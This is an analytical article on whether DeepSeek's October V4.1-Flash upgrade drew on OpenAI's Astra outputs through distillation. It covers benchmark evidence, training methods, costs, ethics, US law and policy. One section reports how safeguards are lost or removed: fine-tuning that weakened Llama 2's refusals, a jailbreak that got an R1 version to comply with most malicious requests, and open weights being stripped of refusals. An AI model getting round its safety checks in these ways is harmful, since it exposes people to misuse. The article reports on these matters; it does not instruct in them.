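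The argument also assumes that nothing else DeepSeek changed made the model worse. If another change had lowered the Terminal-Bench score by two points, Astra's outputs could have added as many as 13.1 points. And if DeepSeek repeated post-training from an earlier stage, Astra's answers may have replaced older examples. The difference in scores would then measure how much better Astra's answers were than the examples they replaced.

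The table compares the October gain with the progress DeepSeek had made since July. The V4-Flash and launch scores come from the technical report.

| Test | V4-Flash, July | Launch version | 1017 version | October's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 7.0 | 31.2 | 42.3 | 31% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 54.4 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 12% |
| AutomationBench | 37.7 | 54.8 | 60.5 | 25% |
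| NL2Repo-Bench | 54.2 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 20% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 25.2 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 35% |

Between 65% and 88% of the progress on these tests came before DeepSeek could have made much use of Astra. This comparison slightly understates the October upgrade, because V4.1-Flash is larger than V4-Flash and had new pretraining, and because points usually get harder to gain as scores rise. Still, V4.1-Flash already matched Astra on DeepSWE in September, which is hard to explain if its strength comes from Astra.

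### The July upgrade of V4-Flash

DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Flash in April and an improved version on July 31, 98 days later. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the new version scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, up from the preview's 40, with the same architecture and number of parameters. That put it six points above the larger V4-Pro. The new version also solved 82.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 61.8%, and gained about eight points on a test of customer service in banking.

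Astra went on sale five weeks later, so DeepSeek did not need it to improve a finished architecture by this much. This makes it more plausible that DeepSeek could have produced the October gain without Astra's outputs.

The ten-point rise in July and the five-point rise in October are not a reliable measure of the upgrades' relative sizes. The launch version of V4.1-Flash scored only 40 on the index in September, although it beat the July V4-Flash on every test in DeepSeek's own table. Artificial Analysis had almost certainly made the index harder after July. The July upgrade also started from a preview, which probably left more easy gains than the finished launch version did.

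A larger problem is that DeepSeek did not disclose the training data for the July upgrade. That upgrade's gain came without Astra but may still have involved distillation, because Claude and OpenAI's earlier models were available throughout those months. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek in February of collecting Claude's outputs. If DeepSeek used Claude as a teacher in July and Astra in October, the July result would be evidence that a strong outside teacher helps a great deal. If it used neither, the result would be evidence against that.

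DeepSeek's filtering of pretraining text also fits both readings. According to the V4.1 technical report, the company removes model-written text that adds little information, including the outputs of less capable models. That rule would not remove good answers from a stronger model.

### DeepSeek's own post-training

In its technical report, DeepSeek attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training to better training data and practice environments. It uses elaborate methods to produce both.

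Each practice task consists of a problem, an environment to work in and a system that checks the result. DeepSeek trains its model to write these tasks, rewarding it for ones that are difficult and free of serious errors. For office work, employees and outside partners use the latest model in their jobs and volunteer records of what happened. DeepSeek then builds imitations of the business software they used and turns the model's failures into new tasks.

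DeepSeek builds its programming tasks from real coding sessions and popular public repositories. One agent checks that a project can run in an isolated container, chooses a starting point and designs a new task with tests. Another sets up the container and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector reads their transcripts to look for faulty tests or ways to cheat. If it finds problems, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through the checks again.

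DeepSeek then trains the model on these tasks with reinforcement learning, in several harnesses. By the time of V4.1, it was running millions of isolated environments at once. It also merged the weights of models from separate training runs and started further runs from the merged models. The merged models scored higher and used fewer tokens, the same two improvements DeepSeek later announced for the 1017 version. Scores on coding tests were still rising as DeepSeek added more reinforcement learning, so it could plausibly have improved the launch version in October by continuing the same training. The report cannot show how much further the scores would have risen.

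The last stage is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and teacher models score it. V4-Flash had more than ten specialist teachers, each trained for one field such as mathematics or coding, and V4.1-Flash had more than 40. The technical report does not name them, but it says that the best teacher for a field may come from a different stage of model development, which suggests that many or all were DeepSeek's own. This stage uses the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so DeepSeek could not have used Astra as a teacher through Astra's ordinary API.

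Astra could have contributed indirectly. DeepSeek could have trained a coding specialist on Astra's answers, then used it to teach the final model some of what it had learned. Astra could also have written reference solutions or inspected tasks, since the technical report describes the agents in the programming pipeline by their jobs without identifying the models used. DeepSeek's own post-training and Astra's outputs could therefore overlap as explanations for the improvement.

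### Where a stronger teacher helps most

Reinforcement learning works poorly on tasks that the student almost never solves. DeepSeek's method samples a group of attempts at each task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose success earns 1 and failure 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so training makes the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of +0.75, and the six failures less likely, with a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero. (DeepSeek also penalises long reasoning, so the model could still learn to fail more briefly.)

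If the student succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt and the group has $G$ independent attempts, the chance that it never succeeds is

$$P(\text{no success}) = (1-p)^G.$$

If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a task, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. If a few worked examples from a stronger model raised the success rate to 10%, that share would fall to about 19%, and the model could learn much more from its own attempts. A small number of Astra's solutions to tasks the launch version always failed could therefore have made DeepSeek's reinforcement learning far more productive.

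A developer can get past this obstacle without a stronger model by starting with easier versions of a task and making them harder as the student improves. DeepSeek already adjusts the difficulty of its tasks, so it had this option.

The October gains are consistent with the model learning from Astra's outputs what it could not yet do. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra was 26.7 points ahead of the launch version, and the upgrade closed 42% of that gap. On DeepSWE, where the launch version had already matched Astra, the upgrade added only 2.8 points. However, two tests are weak evidence, and the launch version also had much more room to improve on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In its technical report, DeepSeek had named that benchmark as a remaining weakness, so it had good reason to work on it with or without Astra's outputs.

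DeepSeek's explanation for this weakness gives some further support to the view that Astra's outputs contributed to the improvement. DeepSeek wrote that tasks like those in Terminal-Bench 4.0 require expert knowledge, and that pretraining largely determines how well a model does on tests of knowledge. Yet the model's Terminal-Bench score rose by more than a third in five weeks, apparently without new pretraining. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, another test of knowledge, rose too. Astra's answers could have supplied some of the missing knowledge, but more reinforcement learning could also have taught the model to make better use of what it already knew. The scores alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

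The upgraded model's shorter outputs are no better as evidence of Astra's influence. OpenAI says it trained Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens with fewer retries, so a model trained on its transcripts might become more concise. DeepSeek's length penalty and merged models could have had the same effect.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning in the R1 experiment

The best-known direct comparison of the two kinds of training comes from DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1. DeepSeek started with two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's open model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and the other on examples written by R1, a much larger model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, the copy trained on R1's examples got 72.6% of the answers right at the first attempt, and the copy trained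 with reinforcement learning got 47.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they scored 57.2% and 40.2%, respectively.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train the distilled Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This fairly small set of good answers improved the models more than a long reinforcement learning run did. If the same were true of V4.1-Flash, training on Astra's outputs could easily have produced most of the October gain.

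But the R1 experiment was unusually favourable to distillation. DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning traces, while Astra's customers do not see its raw reasoning. Anthropic's experiment with summarised traces suggests that this difference matters. The Qwen model was also small and had not yet gone through DeepSeek's post-training, so it had a lot to learn from R1. V4.1-Flash is far larger and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation from more than 40 teachers.

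DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but thought that going beyond the current limits of intelligence might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

The 1017 version scores slightly higher than Astra on DeepSWE. Distillation could still produce this result, because a student model can outperform its teacher when the developer filters the teacher's answers.

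Suppose the teacher solves each of a set of tasks 60% of the time. If the developer collects four independent attempts per task and keeps those that pass the tests, the chance of getting at least one correct solution to a given task is $1 - 0.4^4$, or about 97%. A student trained on the correct solutions could come to solve such tasks more than 60% of the time. Suppose instead that the teacher always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its average score would be the same, but more attempts wouldn't solve any more tasks, so the student would have no correct examples for the other 40%.

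How much distillation can improve a student model depends on whether the teacher's failures are occasional or consistent. The student may also solve tasks that the teacher cannot, especially if it had other teachers or was later trained on its own attempts. The launch version had matched Astra's score on DeepSWE before DeepSeek had time to train it much on Astra's outputs. Two models with the same score can fail on quite different tasks, so Astra could still have helped in October, mainly with the tasks that it solved and the launch version did not.

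### What a set of Astra answers would cost

A useful collection of Astra's answers would probably have cost DeepSeek between a hundred thousand and a few million dollars. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $1 per million cached tokens, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* page, and $50 per million output tokens, according to its announcement. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, puts the price of writing new input to the cache at $12.50 per million tokens. The documentation for LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many models, lists two slower services, Batch and Flex, at half the price.

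The following estimates illustrate the scale and do not describe any known purchase by DeepSeek. For single answers, they use 800,000 examples, as in the R1 experiment, with 1,000-token prompts. The output includes hidden reasoning, which the customer pays for but does not see. For agent work, they use 10,000 tasks with four attempts at each. Every attempt starts with a 5,000-token prompt and takes 50 steps, in which Astra writes 2,000 tokens and the tools return 3,000.

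| Illustrative collection | Standard price | Half price |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 answers with 5,000 output tokens each | $208,000 | $104,000 |
| 800,000 answers with 20,000 output tokens each | $808,000 | $404,000 |
| 40,000 agent transcripts of 50 steps each | $570,000 | $285,000 |

One agent transcript costs $14.25 at the standard price: $6.13 for 6.125 million cached tokens, $3.13 for 250,000 new input tokens and $5.00 for 100,000 output tokens. Much longer transcripts would cost disproportionately more because each request resends the earlier input and OpenAI charges higher rates for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens.

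The long answers and agent transcripts together would have cost about $1.4 million, or roughly 10 million yuan, a thousandth of what Tencent alone invested in DeepSeek. DeepSeek could have afforded this, but getting the data unnoticed could have been harder. To collect 800,000 answers in 30 days, it would have needed to send more than 18 requests a minute, day and night.

We can't tell from the low cost which view is right. Forty thousand transcripts would be few compared with what DeepSeek's own models produce in millions of practice environments, so Astra's outputs were probably a small part of the training data by volume. But their value would have depended on which tasks DeepSeek chose.

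### The experiment that would separate the two views

DeepSeek could find out how much Astra's outputs contributed by training the October upgrade again without them. It would start from the same weights, use the same tasks and amount of computing, and replace each Astra answer with a solution from one of its own models. If the tasks changed too, DeepSeek could not separate their effect from that of Astra's answers. It would also need to repeat each run a few times, because reinforcement learning results vary between runs.

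A fuller experiment would test Astra's outputs and the additional reinforcement learning separately and together. The table shows what the Terminal-Bench 4.0 results might look like if DeepSeek used both in October. The 31.2 and 42.3 are DeepSeek's scores for the launch and 1017 versions, and the other two numbers are invented.

| | Without Astra's outputs | With Astra's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Without more reinforcement learning | 31.2 | 37.0 |
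| With more reinforcement learning | 38.0 | 42.3 |

In this example, Astra's outputs add 5.8 points to the launch version, or 52% of the total gain, but only 4.3 points, or 39%, to a model that has already had more reinforcement learning. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two kinds of training partly improve the same skills, so whichever is applied first accounts for more of the gain. If Astra's examples instead made the reinforcement learning more productive, the combined gain would be larger than the sum of the separate gains. Either way, there may be no single percentage of the improvement that "comes from Astra". The score in the lower left of the table is the most relevant to the dispute, since it measures how good the 1017 version would have been without Astra.

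Outsiders cannot run this experiment because they do not have DeepSeek's October data. They could run a rougher version by training two copies of the public launch weights, one on Astra's answers to a set of new tasks and the other on the launch version's own correct solutions to the same tasks. If the Astra copy improved by only a point or two more on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra's outputs probably did not produce most of the 11-point gain. A much larger advantage would show that they could have produced most of that gain, though not that DeepSeek used them that way. Training would need much more hardware than the eight-GPU server that can run the model, because it also has to store gradients and other working data for the weights it changes.

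## Whether training on a competitor's outputs is wrong

The US and Chinese governments both accept distillation as a technique. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it "legitimate and useful" in the same advisory that accuses DeepSeek of abusing it, and China's commerce ministry calls it neutral and widely used, eSecurity Planet reported. They disagree about permission. OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as "the systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning" to train or improve another model. By that definition, the same training run would be acceptable if OpenAI agreed to it.

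If DeepSeek used false accounts to get Astra's answers, it acted wrongly because it deceived the seller and broke the conditions of sale. It is much harder to show that learning from another model's answers is wrong in itself. It is unclear from published accounts of The Information's report whether DeepSeek bought the answers openly, through a reseller or under false names.

### OpenAI's terms and the question of consent

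OpenAI's services agreement for businesses, in the version dated May 1, 2025, forbids customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with limited exceptions. Customers also may not resell access to their accounts, trade API keys or get around usage limits. OpenAI's *Business terms* separately ban "model extraction or stealing attacks". A developer that collected Astra's answers through a network of resold accounts would break several of these rules.

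*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, all complained in February that Chinese firms were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns. Their main moral argument is that a customer who accepts the terms has made a promise, and that breaking it gives the customer an unfair advantage over competitors who keep it.

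Critics reply that OpenAI built its own models on other people's writing, mostly without asking. The New York Times sued the company over this in December 2023. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. The charge of hypocrisy has some force, because if a company may train a model on a newspaper's articles without the newspaper's consent, it is not obvious why another company should be barred from training one on Astra's answers.

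OpenAI can answer that its customers agreed to its terms, while most authors whose work it used had no contract with it. But many websites also forbid automated copying in their terms. OpenAI can also argue that a distilled model competes directly with the model it was trained on, though newspapers make the same complaint about chatbots that summarise the news. Even if OpenAI treated authors unfairly, that would not release DeepSeek from any terms it had agreed to.

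Another objection is based on ownership, since OpenAI assigns all its rights in the output to the customer. The open-model developer Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that customers may therefore publish the output under an open licence, and that OpenAI's restrictions do not bind whoever uses it next. This is a good argument for third parties who find the output online and never agreed to OpenAI's terms. It does not help the original customer, who owns the output but has promised not to train a competing model on it.

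### Free-riding and cheap open models

Anthropic argues that distillation gives a competitor powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Wildeford cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024 (*China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). By comparison, the illustrative collection of Astra answers in the previous section would have cost about $1.4 million. A sponsor of an October bill on distillation told Johnson (2026) that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

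In their advisory, the US agencies also say that DeepSeek's accounts of its costs are misleading. They say its figure of $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out the true cost of the data it allegedly distilled.

But comparing $18 billion with $1.4 million exaggerates the saving. The $18 billion paid for many models and for finding out which methods work, and a company that trains on a competitor's outputs must still pretrain a capable model of its own. DeepSeek had also made most of its progress on agent tests before it could have used much Astra data.

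Defenders of open models argue that the public benefits from them. A million output tokens cost 60 cents from V4.1-Flash at off-peak prices and $50 from Astra. Constantin reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called Chinese open models "excellent" in July and urged the US government to let American firms use them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this, since companies that run their own models need chips. Even strong critics of Chinese models concede part of the point. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative with the price and performance the market demands.

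Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, notes that the borrowing goes both ways, because prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. This is a fair reply to the claim that the exchange is a one-way loss for the United States, but it does not answer the complaint about consent, because Chinese developers publish those models under licences that allow such use.

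The unresolved question is how distillation will affect investment. If competitors can cheaply copy each new model, companies may spend less on developing the next one, and there would eventually be less to copy. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks after the October report, so distillation had not stopped it from improving its models. But OpenAI had probably already paid for most of that work, so the release is weak evidence of how it will invest over several years.

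### Distillation and export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to preserve its lead in AI. Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese developers catch up despite these controls, and that people then mistake their progress for proof that the controls don't work. The company called for tighter controls on these grounds in July, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

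Anthropic also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit it too. This part of the argument is weaker, because the American company's computers generate the teacher's answers and training on them takes comparatively little computing. The 800,000 long answers priced in the previous section contain at most 16 billion tokens, or about 0.04% of the 45 trillion that DeepSeek used in the first stage of training V4.1-Flash. Chips matter much more for that first stage and for large-scale reinforcement learning. A country could therefore lose part of its lead to distillation even if it enforced its chip controls well.

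Another concern is how China uses the models. CNAS reports that Chinese security agencies have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for military modernisation and mass surveillance. For example, Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model.

This is an argument against capable Chinese AI in general, and it would apply equally if DeepSeek had never used another company's outputs. It will persuade people who want the United States to keep its lead. A user in a country that depends on cheap open models may reasonably disagree.

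### Whether a student inherits its teacher's safeguards

Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the safeguards of the models they learned from. This is clearly true of safeguards outside the model, such as programs that scan requests for signs of misuse, because training on text cannot copy them. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests if its training data contains refusals, but a developer who wants a model that programs better will ask the original model for code and usually discard any refusals.

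Training on harmless answers can weaken a model's existing safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions that Stanford researchers had assembled with answers from an OpenAI model. Llama 2 then gave harmful answers to about 16% of harmful requests, up from under 1%.

A developer can repair this with safety training, and DeepSeek seems to have done some, since the original V4.1-Flash refused nearly all the harmful prompts in Prime Intellect's test. Earlier DeepSeek models were much easier to manipulate. CAISI reported in September 2025 that a version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The American models it tested complied with 8%.

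None of these tests isolates the effect of distillation, since DeepSeek's safety training could be weaker or stronger than OpenAI's for other reasons. Together they suggest that a distilled model does not automatically inherit safeguards but can still have them. Its developer decides how many resources to put into replacing them.

That developer can also add restrictions the teacher model lacks. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

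Open weights are a bigger safety problem than lost refusals, because anyone can modify an open model to stop refusing, as someone has already done with V4.1-Flash. The House committees say a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from a recent open model by the Chinese developer Zhipu. They also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

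Such misuse is possible whether or not a model's developer trained it on a competitor's outputs. Distillation adds to the danger only by making the open model more capable. Its effect on the 1017 version was probably limited in hacking, the most dangerous area, because OpenAI kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities from ordinary customers.

### What the law covers

No court seems to have ruled on one AI developer's claim that another distilled its model. Rulings in related cases suggest that OpenAI's strongest claim is breach of contract and its weakest is copyright infringement.

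For a contract claim, OpenAI would need to show that DeepSeek accepted the terms itself or was responsible for someone who did. If a reseller opened the accounts, OpenAI may have a contract only with the reseller. The agreement also requires binding arbitration for disputes, which normally is private and sets no precedent.

OpenAI could claim lost profits if a customer broke the ban on training competing models, but the agreement caps total damages at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, or about $1.4 million for the illustrative purchase. The cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, which would probably include a deliberate campaign using false accounts.

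American courts might also refuse to enforce the ban. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that copyright law overrode the social network X's contract claims against Bright Data, which had copied public posts. Also in 2024, Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford argued that AI developers' restrictions on outputs may be largely unenforceable. They noted that no developer had tried to enforce such terms beyond suspending accounts.

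Copyright gives OpenAI little basis for a claim. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in a case about an AI-made image. Even if Astra's answers were protected, OpenAI has assigned its rights in them to its customers. Training a competing product on protected text can be unlawful, and in February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence for training a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' case summaries. But people wrote those summaries, so the ruling does not extend copyright to Astra's answers.

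Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers that OpenAI sells to any customer hardly qualify on their own, and the law allows people to work out how a product functions by studying it. However, a federal appeals court held in 2020 that using a bot to copy a large part of an insurance quotation database could be misappropriation, even though each quotation was public. OpenAI would have a better case over hidden reasoning traces, because it tries to keep them from customers, but the agency accounts of the October report do not mention traces.

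The main American hacking law forbids unauthorised access to computers. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that people do not break it merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. A paying customer who trains a model on Astra's answers would probably be safe under that ruling. The legal risk is greater for a developer that keeps opening accounts after OpenAI has banned it. In 2016, an appeals court found that a company had broken the same law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses.

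Winning would not guarantee payment, because American court judgments are hard to enforce in China. An arbitration award would be somewhat easier to enforce, since China has joined the international convention on such awards. Chinese courts can still refuse on public policy grounds, however. In practice, OpenAI's most useful remedy is to close accounts, and Uren doubts that the United States can defeat the network of intermediaries that replaces the closed accounts.

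### What Washington did in 2026

The American government has mostly accused, advised and investigated. In February, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo about DeepSeek. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, describes the memo. In April the committee published an investigation, summarised in its *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). In a memo the same month, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China-based distillers of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, in a passage quoted by ASIS International.

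The administration has also threatened sanctions. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they could follow within weeks, according to Constantin. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by October 15 the Commerce Department had not responded to distillation by adding any company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation either. Zhou found that Washington was relying instead on technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

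Congress has several bills under consideration.

- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would direct the government to identify and sanction companies that improperly copy American models. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it, according to PixelMind AI. On November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.
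- A bipartisan bill announced on October 22 would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on countering distillation, Johnson reported.
- A third bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. It was moving through Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Any of these that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce it again.

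Almost all of these measures came before October 28, so they could not have cited the claim about Astra. The exception is the House committees' report of November 20, which concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Its recommendations include penalties for illicit extraction. Its main findings do not mention Astra, and its foreword relies on earlier federal investigations. No American measure seems to be based on the 1017 version.

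### What the dispute means for businesses using the model

A business that runs the 1017 version under the MIT licence faces little risk of a claim from OpenAI, because it has made no promise to OpenAI about the answers DeepSeek may have used, and OpenAI probably has no copyright in them. The licence does not remove the risk entirely, because DeepSeek can license only its own rights. The model also comes without a warranty, so the business could not expect DeepSeek to cover the costs of a claim.

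A business that is also an OpenAI customer must still follow OpenAI's terms. It may compare the two models or use both. It would break the terms if it trained the 1017 version further on answers from its OpenAI account and sold the result as a competing model.

Government action is the larger risk, and how large it is depends on how the business uses the model. An Entity List designation restricts what others may export to DeepSeek, but it would not normally prevent a company from running weights it already has. Treasury sanctions could go further by stopping payments to DeepSeek, which would affect API customers first. Companies that sell to the US government may also have to keep Chinese models out of their products because of the purchasing bans Zhou describes.

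Companies may have to explain their choice of model even if no law forbids it. The House committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an inquiry into the models' origin, training and possible unauthorised distillation. A business can prepare by recording which products contain the 1017 version and testing a replacement.

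Future versions may come on worse terms. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither change would take away copies of the 1017 version that businesses have already downloaded under the MIT licence, so a company that depends on the model would benefit from keeping a copy of the weights.
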